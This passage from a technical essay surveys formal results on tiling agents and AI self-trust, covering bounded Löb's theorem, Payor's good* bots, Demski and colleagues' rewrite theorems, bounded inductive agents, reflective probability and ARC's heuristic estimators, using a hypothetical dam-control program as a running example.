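The lower bounds concern contradictions. To judge a successor's actions, we also need a result that covers other sentences and proofs whose length may vary from night to night. Critch (2016) proves one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which was published in a journal in 2019.

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "the successor's action on night k keeps the water below its mark". Let f(k) be a computable limit on the length of proofs of p(k). Suppose T has a single proof of

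for every k, if T proves p(k) within f(k) symbols, then p(k)

Then, if f grows fast enough, there is a threshold K such that T also proves

for every k > K, p(k)

How fast f must grow depends on E(m), the length of a proof in T that a proof of m symbols exists, which plays the role of Friedman's h. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every multiple of E(c · log k). Critch expects E to be roughly linear for practical theorem-provers. In that case f only has to outgrow every multiple of log k, so √k grows fast enough but 50 · log k does not. T must also be able to represent computable functions, write numbers in binary and use abbreviations.

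The proof adapts Löb's original argument while keeping track of lengths:

1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) is much smaller than f(k). Construct a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if T proves ψ(k) within g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose T does prove ψ(k) within g(k) symbols. T can also prove that this proof exists, at a cost of E(g(k)) symbols. Together these give a proof of p(k), and for large k it fits within f(k) symbols.
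3. By the assumption of trust, p(k) follows. T has now derived p(k) from the supposition in step 2, and that derivation is exactly what ψ(k) asserts. So T has one proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k.
4. Substituting a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k the result is shorter than g(k), which makes the supposition true, and p(k) follows.

Suppose the successor's safety proof on night k may be up to k symbols long. If the predecessor had one proof in its theory T that all of the successor's safety proofs are correct, T would also prove that every action after some night K is safe. If any of those actions were unsafe, T would be unsound. A predecessor with a sound theory can therefore have such a proof only if T already proves that all those actions are safe, and then it doesn't need to trust the successor's proofs.

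A fixed budget avoids the problem. If the successor may use a million symbols every night, f is constant and the theorem doesn't apply. T can then use its truth definition to give a single proof that covers every night, showing that any safety proof of up to a million symbols is correct. This proof is long, but its length doesn't depend on the number of nights.

Step 4 shows why one proof for all lengths has strong consequences that separate proofs need not have. If T proves separately, for each length, that proofs of that length can be trusted, and each such proof is at least as long as the proofs it covers, then the proof of ψ(k) no longer fits within g(k) symbols. The argument then stops because the supposition in step 2 remains unproved.

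Uniform trust can also hold by design. Critch considers two copies of a program called FairBot in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. The statement "if T proves within k symbols that they cooperate, then they cooperate" is true by the construction of the programs, and T proves it for every k at once. By the theorem, they cooperate for all k above some threshold, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Critch does not calculate the threshold, which depends on how the theorem-prover encodes proofs, so the result does not show whether two copies with a limit of a million symbols would cooperate.

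### Proving that a safety proof will exist

In *working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) suggests that a predecessor prove that whenever a new successor arrives, there will be a proof that this successor is safe. This is weaker than showing in advance that all later proofs are correct, which may not be necessary.

The setting comes from an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone either offers a program X some chocolate or asks whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X can read Y's source code. Accepting chocolate stands for safe behaviour. We want X to accept a wide range of successors, but every program in every chain of successors that starts with X must accept the chocolate. A program that accepts the chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself as successors would be safe, but it would reject a copy with even one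 comment changed.

Payor's first attempt calls X *good* if, in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, all of the programs take the chocolate. Bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. If T's proofs are correct, Bot is good. But to accept a copy of itself, Bot would need T to prove

for every Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good

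Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T can easily prove that Y isn't good. For this Y, the statement therefore means that T never proves a certain falsehood, which amounts to T's consistency, so Bot rejects its own copy.

Payor then changes the definition. Call X *good\** if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good\*. The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good\*. To accept its own copy, it now needs only

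for every Y, if T proves that Y is good\*, then T proves that Y is good\*

This is trivially true, so the new bot accepts itself. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, and the usual methods of self-reference allow that. A commenter noted that all solutions to the definition are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem, after first worrying that there might be many solutions and that bots built on different ones would reject each other.

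The new bot also accepts every successor the old one did, because if T proves that a program is good, it proves that it is good\*. The converse holds only if T is sound, and T can't prove its own soundness. Given that the new bot is good\*, T can prove that its successor provably takes the chocolate, and that the next successor provably provably takes it. Each generation adds another "provably". People who believe that T is sound can remove these, but T itself can't in general.

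This gap between proving a claim and proving that a proof exists also appeared with Con(n), where T needs only about log n symbols to prove that a proof exists. In practice, the new bot finds an actual proof that the next program is good\* before it hands over, and that proof includes the fact that the next program takes the chocolate. So each program has direct evidence about its immediate successor by the time it hands over, although it had none when the chain began.

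The earlier post has a different repair. If X accepts Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if X is good, then Y is good", X accepts every program, including the ones that refuse chocolate. By definition, a good program accepts only good programs, so a proof of the conditional would make it true, and by Löb's theorem the conditional is therefore provable. The post instead counts the steps before a chain can fail. Refusing chocolate is failure in one step, accepting a program that refuses it is failure in two, and so on. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't fail in fewer steps than X. Since X takes the chocolate, it can't fail in one step. Its successors therefore can't either, so X can't fail in two steps, and the same argument continues for any number of steps. This argument also relies on the soundness of the theory at each step.

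*working through a small tiling result* describes its own repair as brittle. The repair works because the definition adds a "T proves" exactly where the successor is about to search for a proof. The new bot would reject a successor that accepts programs when T proves that a proof of their goodness exists. To accept it, the bot would need to infer "T proves φ" from "T proves that T proves φ", which T can't justify for proofs of every length. T can justify it for proofs of bounded length, because whether φ has a proof within n symbols can be checked, and Payor notes that bounded trust would help with this example. Payor also doesn't know which other reasonable successors the bot would reject, and would like a theory of self-trust that yields the repair without special design.

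A commenter on the post proposes accepting a small chance of failure in each generation, as long as the whole chain still succeeds with probability close to one. For example, if generation n fails with probability at most 0.001/2ⁿ, the total risk stays below 0.001. Payor replies that we would first need a reason to trust the probabilities, and that logical inductors guarantee only that bad probabilities occur finitely many times.

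### Budgets along a chain

Payor's bots search for proofs of any length, but Payor expects the construction to work for ordinary programs too. Those programs can search only for proofs up to a limited length, and whether that limit must shrink along the chain depends on what each predecessor has to prove.

Suppose first that each program must prove that its successor's proofs are correct. If this takes r(n) symbols for proofs of n symbols, then a program limited to proofs of b symbols can approve a successor limited to proofs of n symbols only if r(n) ≤ b. The table starts with a limit of a trillion symbols and ignores whatever else approval requires.

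| Cost r(n) of trusting n symbols | First successor's budget | Second | Third | What the known bounds imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20ⁿ | 9 | 0 | – | achievable by checking every string |
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31 | typical of a polynomial upper bound |
| 10n | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | typical of the linear upper bound |
| n | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹² | undecided |
| n/1000 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | undecided |
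| √n | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁸ | 10⁹⁶ | impossible for large n, in the calculus with names |

If approving a successor with a budget of n symbols takes 10n symbols, a program that needs a billion symbols for its nightly safety proofs can be the third successor but not the fourth. The lower bound limits how quickly budgets can grow, but it doesn't show that they must shrink. If approval took n/(log n)² symbols, a trillion-symbol program could approve a successor with about 2,600 times its budget. The linear upper bound guarantees that the budget needn't shrink only if its constant is at most 1. Whether the dam program could approve a successor with a thousand times its budget in this way therefore depends on constants that neither bound specifies. Friedman considers hard numbers for realistic formal systems an important subject for future research.

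Under Payor's criterion, budgets don't have to shrink. A program is good\* for budget b if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves within b symbols that the successor is good\* for budget b. A program that accepts a successor exactly when T has such a proof can show that its own copy is good\* in a few lines, plus the digits of b. With a budget of a million symbols, it can approve the same design with the same budget at every handover.

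Whoever starts the chain can also prove that the whole chain is safe. For a fixed b, Pudlák's method lets T prove that if it proves within b symbols that a program is good\* for budget b, then the program is good\* for budget b. Applying this statement at each link shows that every program in every chain takes the chocolate. The proof is no longer for a million handovers than for 365, its length is at most polynomial in b, and no error accumulates. It may be too long for the programs in the chain to write, but they don't need it to approve their successors. The proof is only as reliable as T is for proofs of that length, so an owner who doubts T can't rely on it.

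If the budget starts at a million symbols and grows a thousandfold at each handover, the program after ten handovers has a budget of 10³⁶. A contradiction within that length would let it approve anything, so a proof that its approvals are safe must also establish roughly Con(10³⁶). That takes about 10³² symbols by the bound of n/(log n)², ignoring the constant. T can certify any fixed number of such handovers given enough room for the proof, but by Gödel's theorem it can't certify all of them at once.

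## Tiling with errors that vanish on average

The dam program can use proof for rules that it either keeps or breaks, such as never letting the water rise above a mark. Most of its choices are matters of degree, and it makes those by comparing expected utilities. The third theorem in *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, is a tiling result for agents that choose this way. The result is exact, but it assumes the agent knows more about its own reasoning than a program with limited computing time could. An unsigned note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to prove a weaker result, in which errors vanish on average.

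### Updateless decisions

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on the result refuses to pay after seeing heads, because paying would then only lose it $10. Before the toss, it therefore has a reason to rewrite itself so that it will pay, whereas an updateless agent pays without a rewrite.

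In Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, the agent fixes its whole policy at once, which makes trust trivial. In the original version, UDT 1.0, it picks one response at a time, using its original beliefs and without knowing how it responds to other observations. This can leave it with a worse outcome, as in an example from Demski and colleagues. An agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If, at the second press, it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. Such an agent would gain by fixing its second press in advance.

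Their second theorem rules out these traps by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent's trust then doesn't depend on what it knows about how it decides. In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure.

### Five assumptions and a chain of inequalities

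Suppose the dam program can observe either a calm evening or a flood alarm, and tonight is calm. It can make an ordinary move, such as leaving the gates half open, or it can rewrite itself. A rewrite combines an outward move tonight with a hard-wired response to an alarm, such as opening the spillway. The theorem needs five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires of the dam program |
|---|---|
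| Limited Self-Modification | A rewrite fixes exactly one response, to a different observation, and that response is not itself a rewrite. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A rewrite is worth exactly as much as making the same outward move tonight and giving the hard-wired response to an alarm anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Knowing only that its alarm response will be "the one from the best pair of moves", the program expects at least as much as from the best pair written out. |
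| Action Coordination | The program is certain that the alarm response that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The program is certain that it responds to an alarm with whatever looks best by its own estimates. |

The proof starts from the expected utility of a rewrite and replaces it step by step with something at least as high.

| Expected utility of | Compared with the line above | Reason |
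|---|---|---|
| Rewriting tonight to hard-wire the spillway | | |
| The same outward move tonight, and the spillway on an alarm | equal | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| The best ordinary move tonight, and the spillway on an alarm | at least as high | The rewrite's outward move is one of the ordinary moves |
| The best pair of moves | at least as high | The spillway is one of the possible alarm responses |
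| The best ordinary move tonight, and "the alarm response from the best pair" | at least as high | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| The best ordinary move tonight, and "the alarm response that looks best by itself" | equal | Action Coordination |
| The best ordinary move tonight, with nothing specified about alarms | equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

Therefore, no rewrite can look strictly better than the best ordinary move. The program only has to model how it would choose, without predicting that it would open the spillway, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle.

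The result doesn't cover the handover to a version that computes a thousand times longer, because that could change the response to every observation. Demski and colleagues expect a better theorem could allow many more kinds of rewrite, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has seen only part of the consequences. By contrast, the program can leave a gate open for one night and check the water in the morning.

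### Knowing the value of an unknown move

Suppose the program expects a utility of 0.9 from leaving the gates half open tonight and opening the spillway if there is an alarm, and 0.6 from using the main gates on an alarm instead. Its maximisation would select the spillway, but the program hasn't computed this yet and gives each response a probability of 50%. It therefore expects only 0.75 from leaving the choice to its maximisation. Hard-wiring the spillway seems to gain 0.15, although the program would have opened the spillway anyway.

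Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this case by requiring the 0.75 to be at least 0.9. Demski and colleagues illustrate this assumption with the chess player. It sets only a lower bound, so a program that expected 0.95 from its own choice would also satisfy it. An agent that overestimates the value of its later decisions can therefore meet the assumption, and the theorem shows only that the agent wants no rewrite, not that its trust in itself is justified.

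The last two assumptions also require the program to be certain how it decides and certain that its separate decisions fit together. It must remain certain when it supposes that it makes any one of its possible moves tonight, so it must give each of those moves a nonzero probability. The program also has expectations about the results of its own expectations, so its beliefs must describe themselves. Demski and colleagues mention a 2013 framework by Paul Christiano and others that allows this without contradiction, but no feasible computation can carry it out.

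### A conjectured route through logical induction

Demski and colleagues want to replace their all-knowing agent with a logical inductor. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that commits itself at the start therefore also commits to any mistakes in those beliefs. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* makes a related objection to "premature tiling", arguing that a theory of agency should explain how to build agents that perform well.

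A variant of the coin problem suggests a remedy. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay whenever the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking like the practice tosses, using them unless it sees a good reason not to.

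To state this precisely, they need to define what an agent observes when it merely thinks. Their answer is its whole list of current prices. But a sentence that spells out the list is far longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor has no price for that sentence. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat extends the inductor's beliefs to such long sentences, so that each day's change of prices becomes an ordinary Bayesian update. The extension has to satisfy

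Pₙ₋₁(φ) = the sum, over every possible price list Q for day n, of Pₙ₋₁(day n's list is Q) · Q(φ)

Today's price then exactly equals the inductor's expectation of tomorrow's price. This is self-trust at a stated time with no error term, but it is a weak condition. An inductor that assigns probability 1 to its prices never changing satisfies the equation, even if its prices later change.

Demski and colleagues propose two further conditions. The expectation of a sum of two quantities should equal the sum of their expectations, and an inductor that believes a general law should apply it to particular cases, even those stated in very long sentences. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 tile.

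### Agents that test promises

The 2026 note borrows its learning method from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, who set a standard for agents that make one decision after another with limited computing time. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* does something similar, recommending an option and promising a reward. A *bounded inductive agent* meets two conditions:

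- **No overestimation on average.** For any tolerance, the average of estimate minus reward over the first T rounds eventually stays below it.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the hypothesis's total reward must fall behind its total promises without limit.

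Suppose one option always pays 0.6 and the other pays a different distant binary digit of π in each round. The hypothesis "take the 0.6, and expect 0.6" is always right, so the agent's estimate can be below 0.6 in only finitely many rounds. Since the agent doesn't overestimate on average, its average reward must be at least 0.6 in the limit. If it can't predict the digits, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it must take the 0.6 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

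This standard uses only the rewards the agent receives, whereas regret also depends on what the rejected options would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Whichever the agent takes, the other would have paid at least 0.5 more, so the agent's regret never shrinks. A bounded inductive agent learns to take the 0.5.

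They build such an agent by running an auction among hypotheses. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance each round and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers.

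No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. The allowances for the first 1,000 rounds add up to about 12.3, so the average overestimation over those rounds is at most about 0.012. This finite-time guarantee applies only to the average.

Coverage has no such guarantee. Suppose the first hypothesis wins every auction by promising 0.8 and delivering it, while the fifth could deliver 0.9. The fifth can't win until its allowance reaches 0.8, which takes about 270 million rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n · i²), it would take about 115 rounds, but the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds would rise to about 0.10. A larger allowance lets the agent discover good advice sooner but weakens the limit on its overconfidence.

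These agents are also *myopic*: they learn to maximise the current round's reward, regardless of what happens later. A rewrite matters mostly through its later effects, so a theorem about rewrites has to fit those effects into a single round.

### From exact faith to a small average loss

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is unsigned and undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025. It begins by weakening Faith in Joint Argmax so that the program may expect up to ε less from "the alarm response from the best pair" than from the best pair written out. This adds ε to one line of the chain of inequalities, and the remaining steps leave it unchanged. So no rewrite can look better than the best ordinary move by more than ε, which is 0.15 in the spillway example. If the program can make many different observations, ε has to be large enough for the worst pair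 of them.

The note treats the program's certainties in a similar way. Suppose two descriptions of what the program does coincide whenever some event occurs. Their expected utilities then differ by at most the probability that the event fails to occur given one description plus the probability that it fails to occur given the other. If Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure each fail with probability 1% under each description, each adds 0.02 to the bound. A faith error of 0.05 brings the total to 0.09. These proofs are correct given their premises. They add only three errors, while Sam's theorem about a fixed number of nights adds dozens. However, they concern a rewrite of a single response.

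To make the errors shrink, the note treats each pair of moves as one option for a bounded inductive agent. The agent faces the same finite table of pairs in every round, and each pair has a fixed true value. The *loss* in a round is v, the highest true value in the table, minus the true value of the pair the agent chose. For every pair, the agent covers a hypothesis that recommends the pair and promises slightly less than its true value. The note assumes that the average reward from playing a pair tends to its true value, so the average reward from following each hypothesis eventually exceeds what it promises, and the agent's estimate must eventually come arbitrarily close to v. Since the agent doesn't overestimate on average, its average loss tends to zero.

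We can split the average loss over the first T rounds into three parts:

average loss = (v − average estimate) + (average estimate − average reward) + (average reward − average true value of the chosen pairs)

The auction gives an explicit bound only for the middle part, which is at most 0.012 after 1,000 rounds. The first part depends on how soon coverage raises the estimates, and the last part depends on how quickly the rewards average out. The note gives no rate for either, so it gives no rate for the average loss.

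The loss also measures something different from faith. In the spillway example, the program could open the spillway at every alarm and lose nothing, yet still expect only 0.75 from "whatever my maximisation selects". The note uses the true value of the chosen pair where the original assumption uses the program's own expectation. Coverage pushes a bounded inductive agent's estimate of its own choice up towards v, but the note's main theorem concerns a logical inductor's expectations, and connecting the two requires further assumptions.

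### The assumptions that remain

By the main theorem, the amount by which a rewrite looks better than the best ordinary move, averaged over the rounds, tends to zero. The theorem keeps Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness, and it requires the agent's beliefs and rewards to be reliable on every set of rounds that a program with the agent's time limit can pick out. It also needs assumptions about how the program's decisions relate to one another.

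| Assumption | Meaning for the dam program |
|---|---|
| Honesty | The truly best response to a calm evening is not a rewrite. |
| Independence | Tonight's move reveals nothing about how the program would respond to an alarm. |
| Dominance | One ordinary move is strictly best tonight, whatever the response to an alarm. |
| Realised domination (can replace the last two) | The move the program actually makes tonight is among the best, whatever the response to an alarm. |
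| Exploration (can replace all of the above) | The program keeps trying every pair of ordinary moves, but ever more rarely. |

An example in the note shows why independence matters. Suppose leaving the gates half open is worth 0.9 if the program would respond to an alarm by opening the spillway, and 0.2 if it would use the main gates. Shutting the gates is worth 0.8 and 0.1 in the same two cases, so half open is better either way. But suppose also that leaving the gates half open is a sure sign that the program would use the main gates, and shutting them is a sure sign that it would open the spillway. Half open then looks worth 0.2 and shutting looks worth 0.8, so the program shuts the gates. The program would prefer a rewrite that leaves the gates half open and hard-wires the spillway response, because that would yield 0.9.

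The honesty assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the truly best response is never a rewrite, then no rewrite is truly better than the best ordinary move, and the only thing left to prove is that the program's estimates come to reflect this. Replacing independence and dominance with realised domination still requires the honesty assumption, and the program may settle on a suboptimal policy. Only the version with exploration avoids the honesty assumption.

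The step from true values to estimates has a gap in every version. The program can learn from experience that a pair of ordinary moves is worth 0.6 and still value the equivalent rewrite at 0.95, because it has never tried that rewrite. The note argues that reliable rewards bring the two estimates together, but the program receives rewards only for moves it makes, and it explores only ordinary moves. (The note presents this limit on exploration as an advantage, because the program never has to carry out an irreversible rewrite to learn its value.) The gap would close if the program believed in fairness as a general law and applied it to each rewrite. The coherence conditions are meant to ensure this, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that they suffice.

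The note also argues that its condition on beliefs and rewards is the weakest possible. The proof assumes that the program plays the pair with unreliable rewards in a fixed share of rounds. If it played that pair only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, its average loss could tend to zero anyway.

According to the note, the agent can act on the result without any beliefs about its own accuracy, because it only compares its current estimates of the rewrite and of the best ordinary move. This avoids a regress of beliefs about beliefs, but it doesn't help the agent tell whether a particular comparison is inaccurate.

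### What a small average permits on one night

Suppose the dam program's average loss over 1,000 rounds is 0.01, and the best pair of moves is worth 0.2 more than the next best. Each wrong choice then adds at least 0.2 to the total loss. That total is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the program chose wrongly in at most 10/0.2 = 50 rounds, or 5% of them, though one of those wrong choices may be irreversible.

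The same average loss also allows fewer but worse mistakes. If the worst pair is worth 1 less than the best, the program could have chosen the worst pair in ten rounds and the best pair in the other 990. The number of mistakes allowed also depends on the gap between the best and next-best pairs. If that gap is only 0.01, the program could choose the next-best pair in every round and still have an average loss of 0.01, though each mistake would be small. The note gives the program no way to determine when its average loss will reach 0.01.

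As the average error falls, so does the share of wrong rounds, but the number of wrong rounds can grow forever. A mistake bound would at least cap that number, but bounded inductive agents generally can't have one, because their definition requires them to keep testing hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis recommends opening every gate and promises a reward of 1, but the actual reward is 0. As long as the agent's estimates stay below 1, this hypothesis outbids them in every round, and the agent must keep testing it forever. If the hypothesis is first in the auction and the agent otherwise bids 0.8, it can be tested at most nine times in the first 1,000 rounds and 17 times in the first million. These tests barely affect the average, but even the first could flood the valley.

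The note's list of hypotheses contains no false promises, because each promise is slightly below the pair's true value. But writing that list requires already knowing the true values. An agent that has to learn them needs a wider range of hypotheses, some of which promise too much. The definition also assumes that another round always follows, with the same options still available. After a permanent handover, the program may never decide again, and later successes can't average out that loss.

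### Later improvements

Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, reports one published advance, the paper *Communication & Trust*, and calls it incremental. *Understanding Trust* treats rewrites as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. In the new paper, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic for the dam program, since opening a gate might cut the program's power supply. According to abramdemski's (2025) notes on writing the paper, the idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested letting an agent's separate decision points communicate. In another line of work, the post sequence *UDT1.01* adapts UDT to agents with less computing power and includes an algorithm.

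*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* suggests that communication might also help with successors that do their own reasoning. Its proofs use one set of prices to compare a rewrite with the best ordinary move. A successor with its own logical inductor would have its own prices, so the proof would have to relate the two sets. The predecessor might then tell the successor which comparisons its decisions depend on and commit to keeping its beliefs about them reliable, without predicting what the successor will do. The note leaves this question open.

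## Guarantees with a fixed margin of error

A small average error isn't enough to decide on tonight's handover, so the dam program could choose a margin of error in advance and look for a guarantee that already holds within it. Researchers have proposed several, each with a limitation. Some apply to beliefs that no program can compute, or to an estimator that nobody has built. Statistical tests of a successor work in practice, but they cover only the conditions the tester samples from.

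### Knowing one's own probabilities

To trust its later beliefs, a program should at least know its present ones, but exact self-knowledge leads to paradox. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language contains its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences. With such a formula, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to that language's own sentences.

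Let P(φ) be the probability of φ. The probabilities are coherent, and φ may itself mention P. The *reflection principle* requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The first inequality is a fact about the reasoner, and the second is a sentence the reasoner is certain of. If the dam program assigns a 3% probability to a flood, it is certain that this probability lies between 2.9% and 3.1%, and also between 2.999% and 3.001%. The principle never requires it to be certain that the probability is exactly 3%, because the intervals are open, which means they exclude their endpoints.

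The open intervals in the reflection principle avoid the paradox. Let A be a sentence that is true exactly when P(A) is below 1/2. If P(A) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore of A, so P(A) would be 1. If P(A) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that A is false, so P(A) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(A) must be 1/2. A reasoner with exact self-knowledge would then know that P(A) is not below 1/2 and would have to reject A. Under the reflection principle, the reasoner knows only that P(A) is within any given margin of 1/2, and it can assign probability 1/2 to P(A) being slightly below 1/2.

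*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even exact knowledge of only one's own certainties can lead to contradiction. Let λ be true exactly when P(λ) is not 1, and suppose that whenever a reasoner is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain. If P(λ) were 1, the reasoner would be certain that P(λ) is 1, and so certain that λ is false. It can't be certain of this while also being certain of λ, so the theory proves that P(λ) is not 1, and therefore proves λ. But a reasoner that is certain of everything its theory proves must then give λ a probability of 1, which contradicts the proof that P(λ) is not 1.

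The reflection principle avoids this contradiction by allowing a tiny mistake. The principle forces P(λ) to be 1, by the same reasoning as for A. The reasoner is then certain of λ, and therefore certain that P(λ) is below 1, which is false. It is also certain that P(λ) is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on, so its mistake is smaller than any positive fraction.

To prove that such probabilities exist, the 2013 paper takes any coherent assignment P and considers all the coherent assignments that describe P correctly, meaning that they assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b. An assignment that describes itself correctly satisfies the reflection principle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, provided that correct description is preserved in limits. Open intervals ensure this, because if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do all probabilities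 close enough to it. Exact statements such as P(φ) = 0.5 would not, because the probabilities 0.5 + 1/n tend to 0.5 although none of them equals 0.5.

The theorem shows that these probabilities exist, but no program can compute them. They are coherent and give every theorem a probability of 1, so computing them would contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorem, just as computing a logical inductor's limiting prices would. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers the stronger requirement that the probabilities also match the truth about the ordinary whole numbers. No formula of arithmetic can even define such probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then be a truth predicate.

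The computable constructions related to this one give up part of the guarantee. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a tractable algorithm by Christiano that relaxes logical consistency for reasoners with limited computing power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses a *reflective oracle*, which selects a fixed point for players' beliefs about one another's beliefs. A program can compute the resulting beliefs in the limit by revising its answers until they settle, but, as with a logical inductor, it generally can't determine when they have settled.

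A reasoner can also know its own probabilities without trusting them. The program could be certain that it gives a flood a probability of 3% even if the flood is inevitable. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent reasoner satisfying the reflection principle must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. Such a predecessor would therefore be certain that an exact copy of itself is incoherent or violates the principle, although the copy does neither. A version of the principle for expectations avoids this result, but its proof also relies on Kakutani's theorem and does not provide a program.

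### Estimates with unpredictable errors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to understand AI systems, has looked for a condition on single estimates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). An argument can be a proof, a partial calculation or a less conclusive reason to expect a certain value. G has to take account of the arguments it receives, but it doesn't have to find any.

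In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and an argument that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Calculating all twenty digits gives the exact value, 78.

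Christiano and colleagues propose that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their first condition is *iterated estimation*. For every set of arguments Π and every smaller set Π′ contained in it,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Before the estimator processes the argument about √101, its estimate of its later estimate should be 90. If it expected the later estimate to be 90.5, its current estimate should already be 90.5. For the dam program, Π′ could hold the considerations it has had time to process tonight, and Π those its slower successor will have had time to process. Logical inductors have the corresponding property only in the limit, by the self-trust theorems, whereas this equation has no error term and holds for every pair of sets.

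Their second condition, *error orthogonality*, rules out errors that the estimator could predict from its other estimates:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, whenever Π contains both Π₁ and Π₂

Let X be the sixth digit of √101. Suppose the estimator has seen the argument that settles X but still answers 90 for the sum. Its error then tends to be positive when X is high and negative when X is low. The average product of the error and X is 8.25 (the variance of a random digit). The estimator could improve its answer by adding X − 4.5, which would bring the average product to zero.

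Christiano and colleagues raise two objections to their own conditions. The first is that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat". Whenever Y is one of its own later estimates, it could detect this and return its present estimate, without any insight into how its estimates will change. They don't know whether this trick still works for an estimator whose estimate of a sum must equal the sum of its estimates, and which must also respect proofs (never giving a negative estimate for something it has a proof is non-negative). The second objection is that even the simplest instance of either condition contains the estimator's own code, so the conditions give little help in designing it.

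Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the estimator's own estimate of its errors with a measured average. Given a distribution of expressions Y and a quantity X that is easy to compute from Y, an estimator is *X-accurate* if its error times X averages zero over the distribution. Linear regression achieves this for several quantities at once by giving each a weight that minimises the average squared error, but finding the right weights can be very hard. One of their test problems asks for the average product of n related random variables, which is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. There are 654,729,075 ways for 20 variables. Each argument adds up some of these terms, and regression requires counting the terms that two arguments share. They prove that this is as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast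 method.

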